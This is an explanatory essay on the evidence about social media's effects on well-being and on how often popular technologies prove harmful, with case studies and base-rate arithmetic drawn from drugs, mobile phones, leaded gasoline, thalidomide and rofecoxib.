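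This also gives companies a perverse incentive, because they can win users by making life without the app worse as well as by making the app better. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account.

Students would find it hard to leave TikTok even if they all wanted to. The average user still wanted $39 to stay off when the researchers told her to expect that most of her fellow students would stay off too, so she would be tempted to go back even if most of them had left. The researchers compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by staying whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if everyone left.

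Some Instagram and TikTok users wish the app they use did not exist. When asked why they still used it, 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users mentioned the fear of missing out. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, so the fear of missing out isn't the only thing that keeps them on the app.

### Would they want to abolish anything?

To test whether students just dislike technology companies or watching other people stare at their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, which nobody feels excluded for not using. Students valued both their own access and the apps' existence. Only 5% said they would prefer to live in a world without them, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram among users and non-users together.

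This rules out the idea that the questions pushed students into condemning any app they were asked about. But students valued the existence of navigation apps significantly less than their own access to them, so a general dislike of phones or big companies may explain some of the drop for social media too.

The result for Instagram is fragile. Its median user valued the app's existence at about $10, and 54% of users would not pay to be rid of it. The two ways of asking also give different answers about which app is worse. Among users, 33% wanted a world without TikTok and 57% a world without Instagram, but more TikTok users than Instagram users would pay for a campus-wide break. Many TikTok users would apparently like four weeks off the app along with their friends, but don't want it gone for good.

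The sample probably makes TikTok and Instagram look worse than they are. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people who love an app are less likely to volunteer to give it up. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without the app. Most participants were women and all were students, so we can't infer much about older people who use Facebook to keep up with family.

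A bigger problem is that the campus-wide deactivation never happened. The researchers had promised to run one wherever they could recruit two thirds of the students, but at the average college their survey panel covered about 7% of undergraduates. Students put the chance at about 45%, and the researchers admit that their wording came close to deception. So the $24 is what students predicted a TikTok-free month would be worth, and nobody has lived through one to check. (Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.)

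### Paying people to leave

Researchers can test people's predictions with a *deactivation experiment*, in which randomly chosen users stop using a product and researchers compare their outcomes with those of users who continue. Because the choice is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to leave. Yet those who left reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed.

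*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial about 20 times as large, held before the 2020 presidential election. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for just the first week, so that everyone would feel part of a study about leaving.

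Afterwards, participants said how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the answers into an index and calculated

effect = (average of the six-week group − average of the one-week group) / standard deviation of the one-week group

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much people usually differ from each other, lets researchers compare studies that ask different questions.

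| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| p-value on its own | below 0.01 | 0.016 |
| Below 0.05 after adjusting for the study's other outcomes? | yes | no (0.14) |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 52nd. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result might also be a fluke, because the study examined 61 main outcomes, mostly political, and with that many, some will look significant by chance.

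The trial may understate the effect of social media as a whole. People spent all the time they saved by leaving Instagram, and most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, on other phone apps. The trial therefore mostly compared Instagram with other apps, and provides little evidence on how Instagram compares with time away from the phone. Some participants also answered the final survey up to two weeks after their accounts were restored, so their answers partly reflected life with the app. Expectations could instead overstate the benefit of leaving, because people who have heard that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. Having both groups deactivate their accounts for a time reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

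Both deactivation experiments also fit poorly with the trap explanation. If quitting TikTok while others stay makes the average student $55 worse off, we might expect people who quit alone to feel worse, but the participants in these experiments felt slightly better. They may have kept Facebook for reasons that barely affect their mood, such as hearing about parties. Or they may have overestimated how much they would miss. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that students' fear of exclusion may partly be a misperception, in which case some students could escape the trap just by trying life without the app.

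### When a whole college joined Facebook

People who deactivate an account still live among people who haven't. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's early expansion to study what happens when a platform reaches a whole community. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges in stages, so for a while students at some colleges had access while similar students elsewhere did not.

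The researchers compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that had not. This method assumes that both groups of colleges would have followed similar trends without Facebook. Other economists relied on a similar assumption when they used the method to separate OxyContin's effect from national trends.

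Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The study compared whole colleges, so this figure includes any harm to students who never joined and any benefit from having all one's friends on the same site. Bursztyn and colleagues couldn't run a campus-wide deactivation, and this comparison is the closest available substitute, though it measures the effect of Facebook arriving rather than being removed.

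But the Facebook of 2004 was very different from today's social media. It had no news feed, as Allcott and colleagues point out, and students mostly used it on a computer. The result is good evidence that a social network can harm a community that welcomes it, but much weaker evidence about TikTok.

### Small, mixed or no effects

Many psychologists think the case against social media is overstated. In a 2024 review for Nature, Candice Odgers argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects on young people and had mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. She also suggested that mental health problems may lead teenagers to use the platforms more, or differently, rather than the reverse. A 2022 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, covering 226 studies, linked heavier use to slightly more depression and anxiety but also to stronger social connections. The overall link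 with well-being was close to zero.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski quantified the sceptical case in 2019, finding that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004), so a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would report well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower. This difference is about as large as the effect of leaving Facebook, even though 0.4% sounds negligible.

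So the two sides often disagree more about how to interpret the numbers than about the numbers themselves. If the true average effect is 0.06 standard deviations, it adds up to a lot of unhappiness across billions of people, though a typical user would never notice it. It is also far too small to explain the recent decline in young people's emotional state, which Allcott and colleagues put at 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

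An average can also hide very different effects on different people. If leaving Facebook improved the mood of 6% of users by one standard deviation and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would also be 0.06 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues found that women aged 18 to 24 seemed to gain most from leaving Instagram, and people over 35 from leaving Facebook. They hadn't planned these comparisons, so the differences may be due to chance.

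The studies also measure different things.

| Evidence | Who leaves or joins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | One user leaves, friends stay | Reported mood |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Everyone on campus leaves, in theory | What users would pay |
| Facebook's college launch | A whole college gains access | Mental health |
| Surveys of heavy and light users | Nobody | Mood or well-being |

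Surveys are the weakest of these kinds of evidence for showing cause and effect. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own data, the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions. This problem applies equally to surveys that find harm and those that find none. Experiments are better evidence, but the large ones studied adults who agreed to leave a platform for a few weeks, while most of the public debate is about children who have used these apps for years.

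### Meta's own experiment

In 2020, Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. The study became public through a lawsuit by American school districts. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents cited in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Some employees disagreed, including one who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", according to Firstpost.

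Meta says it stopped because the study was flawed. According to Fast Company, its spokesman Andy Stone said the disappointment was over the study's failure to overcome "expectation effects". That is a reasonable objection to a one-week study of people who knew they had quit a much-criticised app, but it is also a reason to run a better study. The plaintiffs say Meta neither published the result nor told Congress the truth about what it knew. In Meta's defence, it also took part in the much larger trial before the 2020 election, under terms that did not let it block publication. That trial handled expectations better and found a small effect in the same direction.

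The plaintiffs chose the documents in the filings, and the filings don't give the size of the effects. They are better evidence about Meta's conduct than about Facebook's effect on its users.

### Courts and age limits

In the Los Angeles trial where Zuckerberg testified, the jury found that Meta and Google had harmed a 20-year-old woman by building products to hook her, and awarded $6 million, according to Claims Journal (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July 2026. Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026) reports that in New Mexico, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case about online predators, and a court ordered the company in August to pay $567 million to address harms to young people.

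Meta settled the largest case on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland. It agreed to pay 51 states and territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). State officials compared the deal to the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, though News From The States reports that Meta has not admitted wrongdoing. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

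These cases are weak evidence about the average user. A jury can rightly find that an app harmed one woman even if it helps most people, and a company may settle a case it expects to win.

Some of the settlement's terms address the trap. Users under 18 will no longer see how many likes a post has, and they will have a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. The limit will fall to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). That condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to TikTok. It also helps the teenagers, who miss less by logging off when their friends have to log off too.

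Governments have begun to set age limits. Australia has banned social media for under-16s since December 2025. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had introduced or proposed restrictions, and five had them in force, according to an AFP count in *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children* (Hürriyet Daily News). Britain plans a ban for under-16s, and the United Arab Emirates has announced one for under-15s. But *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) finds that most governments prefer rules on product design to outright bans.

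Bans could also help settle the scientific argument, because an effective ban takes a teenager's friends off the apps along with her. No deactivation experiment has done this. If most Australian under-16s do stay off, comparing them with teenagers in similar countries should show whether teenagers are happier when they all leave together.

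## How often do popular technologies prove harmless?

Leaded gasoline, cigarettes and OxyContin are well known because they did so much damage. Few historians write about zips or ballpoint pens, which also spread fast, pleased their users and, as far as anyone can tell, hurt hardly anybody. So a list of popular products that turned out to be dangerous can't show how often popular products are dangerous. We would expect to find three disasters whether three out of ten popular technologies were seriously harmful or three out of 3,000.

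Cases chosen because of how they turned out (selection by outcome) can't show the *base rate*, the share of all popular technologies that are seriously harmful. To estimate it, someone would have to list popular technologies without regard to outcome, then count the harmful ones. Nobody seems to have done this for technology in general. Even a good list would miss harms that were still hidden. A careful researcher who drew one up in 1930 would probably have classed cigarettes as harmless.

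### Counting drugs

Medicine does have a proper list of new drugs, because companies can't sell one in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues checked what had happened by that February to all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Fricker reports for the news site ecancer that about 31% had a safety event within ten years of approval, and that the median time to the first event was 4.2 years.

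There were 123 events: three withdrawals from the market, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) and 59 safety announcements. So the base rate of harm is about 31% if any of these events counts, but just over 1% if only withdrawals count. Most of the drugs that got a warning or announcement but stayed on the market were probably still worth taking, with more care.

Many of these problems appeared late because the trials were small and short. According to MDedge, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Such trials can easily miss rare injuries, and they can't detect anything that takes a year to develop. An older study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. Only half of the new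 warnings came within the first seven years.

The FDA has to revise its advice more often when it approves drugs on early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years.

These rates may not apply to other technologies. Drugs are chemicals that companies design to change how the body works, so we would expect more side effects from them than from a new kind of zip. Doctors and manufacturers also report suspected injuries to the FDA, which makes harm easier to find. But the FDA has already kept the worst candidates off the market, and most consumer products face no such test. The 222 drugs also include many that few people ever took, so this count doesn't show how often *popular* drugs prove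 harmful.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Another way to look for harmless technologies is to start with the ones people feared. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting to a minor or imaginary danger. They accepted four as false positives, meaning that a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The counts below come from the full list of verdicts in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

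| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. I̶t̶ The evidence doesn't support this.

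Their definition leaves out scares that alarmed the public but not regulators, and products that are probably safe but hard to prove safe. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they were also too quick to call a risk real, for example when nobody had established a safe level of exposure or when a study had found a correlation that might not be causal. He argued that by such standards even a nonexistent risk could count as real.

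Most of the 88 cases also came from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation, who picked the examples they thought most absurd. If the verdicts are right, finding 28 real risks among those examples counts against the critics. But because the cases were selected this way, four out of 88 is not a reliable estimate of the share of all warnings that prove false.

### Mobile phones and brain tumours

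Researchers have learned a lot more about one of the undecided cases, the mobile phone. Hardly any product has spread as far. Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues report in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* that the world had 8.6 billion mobile subscriptions by 2022, or 108 for every 100 people.

It was reasonable to worry that mobile phones might cause brain tumours, because a phone held to the ear sends radio energy into the head and a cancer might take decades to appear. But radio waves are too weak to break DNA, and at permitted levels they warm tissue only slightly. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classed radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic". It relied mainly on two large case-control studies, which used the same method that Doll and Hill had used to study smoking.

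The method was less reliable this time. Interphone, the largest such study, found no increased risk for 95% of participants, but a modestly higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, among the 5% who reported the most calls. Participants, including those with brain tumours, had to remember years of phone use. When researchers compared the answers with phone companies' records, the heaviest users had reported more than four times as many hours as the companies had recorded. Faulty memory can easily produce a small difference, though it could never have produced the 14-fold difference Doll and Hill found.

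The COSMOS study avoided this problem by asking people about their calls before any of them fell ill and correcting their answers with phone companies' records. It followed 264,574 people in five European countries for a median of seven years (Feychting, Schüz and colleagues, 2024, *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*). In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference in risk.

| Comparison | Ratio of glioma rates | 95% confidence interval |
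|---|---|---|
| Each extra 100 hours of calls | 1.00 | 0.98–1.02 |
| At least 15 years of use, against under 10 | 0.97 | 0.62–1.52 |
| Heaviest tenth of users, against light users | 1.07 | 0.62–1.86 |

Only 149 participants developed glioma, so the last two intervals are wide. The data on long-term users are still consistent with a 52% increase, which would mean about four extra cases a year per 100,000 people. Feychting and colleagues narrowed the range by adding two earlier cohorts. For people with at least ten years of use, the combined ratio was 0.94, with an upper limit of 1.04.

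National cancer statistics provide a separate check. If a share u of the population has used phones for long enough, and phones multiply each user's risk by R, then

new national rate / old national rate = 1 + u(R − 1)

If 90% of people use mobile phones and phones raise the risk of brain tumours by half, the national rate should rise by 45%. In Spain, adult rates of malignant brain tumours rose by 1.7% a year until 1996, probably because scanners improved, and then stayed roughly flat until 2015, according to *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* reports that American rates of most brain tumours were also stable from 2000 to 2021, even in the parts of the head that absorb the most energy from a phone. By contrast, lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose fifteenfold in 25 years.

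Cancer registries were already counting brain tumours before people had mobile phones, so researchers could check for an increase even after nearly everyone had one. Near-universal use of lead had hidden its harms.

Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 articles on radio waves and cancer for the WHO. Mobile phone users had 1.01 times the glioma risk of other people (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13), and the risk did not grow with years of use or hours of calls. The reviewers concluded, with moderate certainty, that phones probably do not cause brain tumours.

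Some scientists disagree. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) argues that the WHO's reviews "provide no assurance of safety". A 2025 review of animal experiments was also more worrying than the human evidence. The Australian radiation agency ARPANSA, where Karipidis works, replied in its *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* that the animal review considered only positive results. It added that, in 2026, two large rat studies from Korea and Japan found no significant change in tumours.

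Officials also haven't settled whether phones and Wi-Fi are harmful. In September 2026 the US health department asked the public for stories of harm from them (Pappas, *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*). Such stories will be very little help in judging whether phones cause a tumour that people also get without them. EMF-Portal reports that an advisory group has asked IARC to reassess radio waves by 2029.

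Mobile phones could still carry a very small risk of tumours, or one that takes more than 30 years to appear, but a large risk is now hard to believe. Users' satisfaction is not evidence for this conclusion, because they could not have noticed a latent harm. The conclusion also covers only tumours, not other harms such as the deaths caused by drivers who text.

### Other products that people feared

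Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American products that contained it had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats probably doesn't operate in humans, and the government dropped the requirement. Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm but still think the warning was justified in 1977, because nobody could have known then that rats were a special case.

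In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, based on 12 children. Large studies found no link, and ten of his co-authors withdrew their support for the finding in 2004. Many British parents had stopped vaccinating their children, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner don't count it as a regulatory false alarm.

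New media repeatedly provoke fears of harm. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In a 2020 paper, the psychologist Amy Orben argues that such fears follow a pattern she calls the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics. Parents and commentators become alarmed about a new medium, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the last panic. Before they have settled much, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

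If people panic about nearly every new medium, then a panic is nearly as likely over a harmless medium as over a harmful one, and the likelihood ratio of a panic is close to 1. This is a good reason not to treat public alarm about social media as evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that social media is safe. Orben argues that research moves too slowly to establish whether a new medium is harmful, so the old panics may have faded because people lost interest rather than because anyone showed that radio or television was harmless. Her examples are also panics that people remember, which makes them another sample selected by outcome.

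### How much a warning sign can show

Some warnings are much more informative than a general panic, but even a good warning will often be wrong if serious harm is rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 popular technologies are seriously harmful, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. The sign would then appear in 8 harmful technologies and 18 harmless ones, so about 69% of the warnings would be false alarms.

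| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Sign does not appear | 2 | 72 | 74 |

Only 8 of the 26 technologies with the sign, about 31%, are harmful. The sign is still useful, because the chance of harm is 10% overall and under 3% for technologies without it. But banning every technology with the sign would ban 18 harmless ones along with the 8 harmful ones.

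The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. If only 1% of popular technologies are seriously harmful, about 4% of those with the sign are harmful. If 30% are, the figure is 63%. Requiring a second, independent sign of the same quality would reduce false alarms. At the original base rate of 10%, 64% of the technologies with both signs would be harmful, but more than a third of the harmful ones would lack at least one sign.

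Whether to act on a sign that is right 31% of the time depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 18 false alarms for every 8 real dangers, acting on all of them is worthwhile if preventing one real harm does more than 2.25 times as much good as acting on one false alarm does damage. A study or a warning label easily meets that condition for a product that might be as harmful as cigarettes, but a ban on something as useful as the mobile phone might not.

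Responding to a false alarm can also kill people. In early 1976, a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had the injection before December, when officials stopped the programme because vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, at least five times as often as everyone else. By then the authorities had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The expected swine flu epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner put the programme's direct cost at more than $120 million, and the government later paid another $83 million in compensation.

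One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have avoided nearly all of the harm. Other officials thought, with some reason, that distributing the doses would take too long once people were falling ill. In 1957, a flu pandemic had arrived earlier than expected, before most of the vaccine was distributed, and killed about 70,000 Americans.

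## Which early signs distinguished harmful technologies from harmless ones?

The table below compares seven possible warning signs across leaded gasoline, cigarettes, prescription opioids, social media and mobile phones. Mobile phones are the harmless case, but only with respect to cancer. ARPANSA's *New study adds to evidence that mobile phones are not associated with* (2025) reports that a second review for the WHO found no link between radio waves and leukaemia, lymphoma, thyroid cancer or mouth cancer. Researchers still dispute whether social media counts as harmful.

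A sign was "visible early" if outsiders could have noticed it within about five years of the product's launch.

| Sign | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Opioids | Social media | Mobile phones | Visible early? | Separates the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury among the most heavily exposed | Yes, 1924 | Yes, by 1950 | Yes, by 1999 | Disputed | Small, probably false | Lead, opioids | Yes, if the effect is large |
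| Known mechanism | Yes | Partly, by 1953 | Yes | Plausible | No | Lead, opioids | Mostly |
| Accumulation in the body or society | Lead in the body | Damage to the lungs | Tolerance and dependence | Rising cost of leaving | Rising cost of going without | Lead, opioids | In the body, yes; in society, no |
| Costs borne by non-users | Yes, predicted in 1922 | Recognised late | Yes, by 2000 | Probably | Not from cancer | Lead, opioids | Poorly |
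| Regret among continuing users | No | Yes, by 2002 | Little evidence | Yes, by 2023 | No bearing on cancer | No | No |
| Unpublished adverse findings by the maker | Partly | Yes, 1953 | Yes | Alleged, 2020 | None known | Only to insiders | Probably |
| Absence of independent research | Yes, for 40 years | Yes, at first | Yes, on long-term use | Yes, at first | Yes, at first | All five | Not at first |

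People who receive a large dose tend to fall ill sooner, so their illness can reveal a danger long before it shows up in everyone else. Needleman and Gee report that New York Times journalists found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at a single plant that made the gasoline additive. The workers' delirium showed that the additive was a powerful poison, which was a good reason to study smaller doses, although it could not show that traces of lead would lower children's IQ. Illness among the most exposed people is a much less reliable sign when the effect is small. For example, the heaviest phone users seemed to get slightly more brain tumours, probably because people misremembered their calls.

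A known mechanism of harm distinguished lead and opioids from phones. Doctors knew that lead damages nerves and that morphine is addictive, but nobody knew of a way that radio waves could cause cancer. However, in his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, Doll's colleague Hill warned against insisting on a mechanism, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on vermin, although lice do spread it.

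If a substance accumulates in the body, a short trial can't establish that it is safe. The Surgeon General pointed out in 1922 that lead poisoning was "of the cumulative type". A technology becoming harder to give up as more people use it is a less reliable sign of harm, because this happens with phones as well as social media.

Harm to non-users and user regret each fail as a warning sign in an important case. Cigarettes mostly killed the people who smoked them, and drivers had no reason to regret buying leaded gasoline.

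Unpublished findings may best distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones, but outsiders usually learn of them too late. Outsiders can sometimes see earlier that a technology's maker controls what researchers publish. For example, General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test leaded gasoline on animals, and the bureau had to submit its drafts to the Ethyl Corporation for "comments, criticism and approval". The bureau's staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters.

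Nearly every new product lacks independent research. The 63 studies in the WHO's review of mobile phones and brain cancer date from 1994 onwards, according to the South China Morning Post's *No link between mobile phones and brain cancer, WHO review confirms*. Phones had been on sale for about a decade by then. A lack of research makes a clean record weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that the product is harmful.

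The table would have been least helpful for cigarettes. In 1920 the absence of independent research was probably the only one of the seven signs anyone could clearly see, and there was presumably no independent research on the zip either.

### Signs that were there either way

Six other signs reassured people about products that turned out to be harmful:

- Speed of uptake failed because, as Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, explains, products spread quickly when their advantages are easy to see and try out, and a product with a latent harm can have such advantages.
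- Satisfaction failed because users could judge only what they noticed, such as a quieter engine or less pain.
- Repeat purchase failed because dependence also brings customers back, as does the fear of being the only one to leave.
- Few complaints failed because people complain only about harms that they recognise and can trace to the product.
- Short trials failed because they ended before slow harms could appear.
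- Expert reassurance paid for by the maker failed because a company has a reason to buy it whether or not its product is safe.

Paid reassurance can be misleading. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, wrote an unsigned editorial in the American Journal of Public Health that supported claims of "complete safety" for the public. But a week before the 1925 conference, he privately told the Public Health Service that he could "quite agree" with an official who thought lead had no business in the human body, though he was afraid that human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

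Complaints about leaded gasoline also became harder to make in 1936, when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising its gasoline. The commission called the gasoline "entirely safe" to the health of motorists and the public.

### Thalidomide: a few strange births

People notice some harms quickly because the injury is so unusual. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1956, also relieved morning sickness. If a woman took it early in pregnancy, her baby's limbs might not form properly, and the hands or feet could grow almost directly from the body. This condition, phocomelia, is so rare that most obstetricians never deliver a baby who has it. *Amelia and phocomelia in Finland* (Pakkasjärvi, Syvänen et al., 2022) cites a worldwide rate of 0.62 per 100,000 births.

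In 1961 the obstetrician William McBride saw three babies with extremely rare abnormalities within weeks at his Sydney hospital. The ward nurses had become suspicious before he did, according to EDSITEment, a US National Endowment for the Humanities education site. If he delivered 200 babies in that time and each abnormality was as rare as phocomelia, he would expect λ = 0.0012 cases, and the chance of seeing three would be about λ³/6, or one in three billion. One doctor's patients were therefore enough to rule out chance.

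Other evidence pointed to thalidomide. In Hamburg, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with phocomelia had taken the drug in early pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press. West Germany had thousands of affected babies, while East Germany, where the drug was not on sale, had none. Canada had over 150 and the United States almost none. Researchers could use a neighbouring country as an unexposed comparison group, whereas those studying leaded gasoline had lost theirs.

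The delay between exposure and visible injury was also short. Pakkasjärvi and colleagues put the sensitive period for the limbs at about 24 to 31 days after fertilisation, so the injury was visible within nine months.

Even so, the manufacturer did not withdraw thalidomide until the end of 1961. About 10,000 affected children had been born by the time it left the market in Germany and several other countries, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. The most heavily exposed patients had shown an earlier warning sign. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter by the doctor Leslie Florence, whose patients had tingling feet and hands after taking thalidomide for eight months to two years. As with the lead workers, this injury was different from the one that later did the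 most damage.

### Rofecoxib: heart attacks among heart attacks

Rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller used mostly for arthritis, caused heart attacks. Older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway, so when a 74-year-old patient had one, her doctor had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Over 80 million people took rofecoxib between May 1999 and September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

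The WHO's international database of suspected drug reactions received its first report of a heart attack in a patient taking the painkiller rofecoxib in late 2003, according to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The database eventually received 2,422 such reports. About 93% of those heart attacks happened before the manufacturer withdrew the drug, but people reported them only after the risk became public.

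Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes. The estimate is very rough because it applies the excess from one long trial, 16 per 1,000 patients, to everyone who had ever used the drug. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the database would have received only about one heart attack report for every 54 extra cases.

The danger of rofecoxib had already appeared in a 2000 trial, in which 0.5% of patients on the drug had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show how much of the difference came from rofecoxib causing heart attacks and how much from naproxen preventing them. Some experts concluded that naproxen was protecting people's hearts, but it would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the whole difference.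 The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo.

### A thousand extra cases

If a product with 10 million users causes 1,000 extra cases of a disease in a year, how easily anyone notices depends on how common the disease is without the product.

| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
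| Background rate per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected cases without the product | 10 | 10,000 |
| Cases with the product | 1,010 | 11,000 |
| Increase | about a hundredfold | 10% |
| Typical random variation | about 3 cases | 100 cases |
| Expected cases if the background rate is uncertain by 20% | 8 to 12 | 8,000 to 12,000 |

The product does equal damage in both columns, but only the rare disease would cause alarm. Chance variation is not the main reason the extra cases of the common disease would be missed. The standard deviation of a count like this is roughly its square root, which is 100 for the common disease. A thousand extra cases are ten times that, so an observer who knew the background rate exactly would be almost certain that something was wrong.

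Nobody knows it exactly, though. If the expected number of cases could be anywhere from 8,000 to 12,000, then 11,000 is unremarkable. Let B be the expected number of cases, E the extra cases and δ the uncertainty in the background rate as a fraction of that rate. The strength of the signal is then roughly

E / √(B + (δB)²)

Researchers usually want a value of at least 2. With δ at 20%, the value is about 270 for the rare disease and 0.5 for the common one. To reach 2 for the common disease, they would need to know its background rate to within about 5%.

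More users would hardly help, because they would reduce the effect of chance but not correct a mistaken background rate. With 100 million users, E, B and δB would all be ten times as large, and the common disease would still score 0.5.

Real background rates vary by far more than 5%. In *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest*, Li, Ostropolets and colleagues (2021) studied the records of 127 million people from before the covid-19 vaccines arrived. Among women aged 65 to 74, yearly rates of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, ranged from 387 per 100,000 in one British database to 1,443 in an American one. The confidence interval for the British figure extended only about 4% either way because it accounted for chance, but not for differences between databases in who was included or how doctors recorded clots.

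Age alone can cause a large error. In one American database, the yearly rate of heart attacks per 100,000 men was 28 among those aged 18 to 34 and 1,400 among those over 85. In a group containing only these two age groups, raising the share of over-85s from 5% to 6% would increase the expected number of heart attacks by 14%, which is more than the entire effect of the product in the example.

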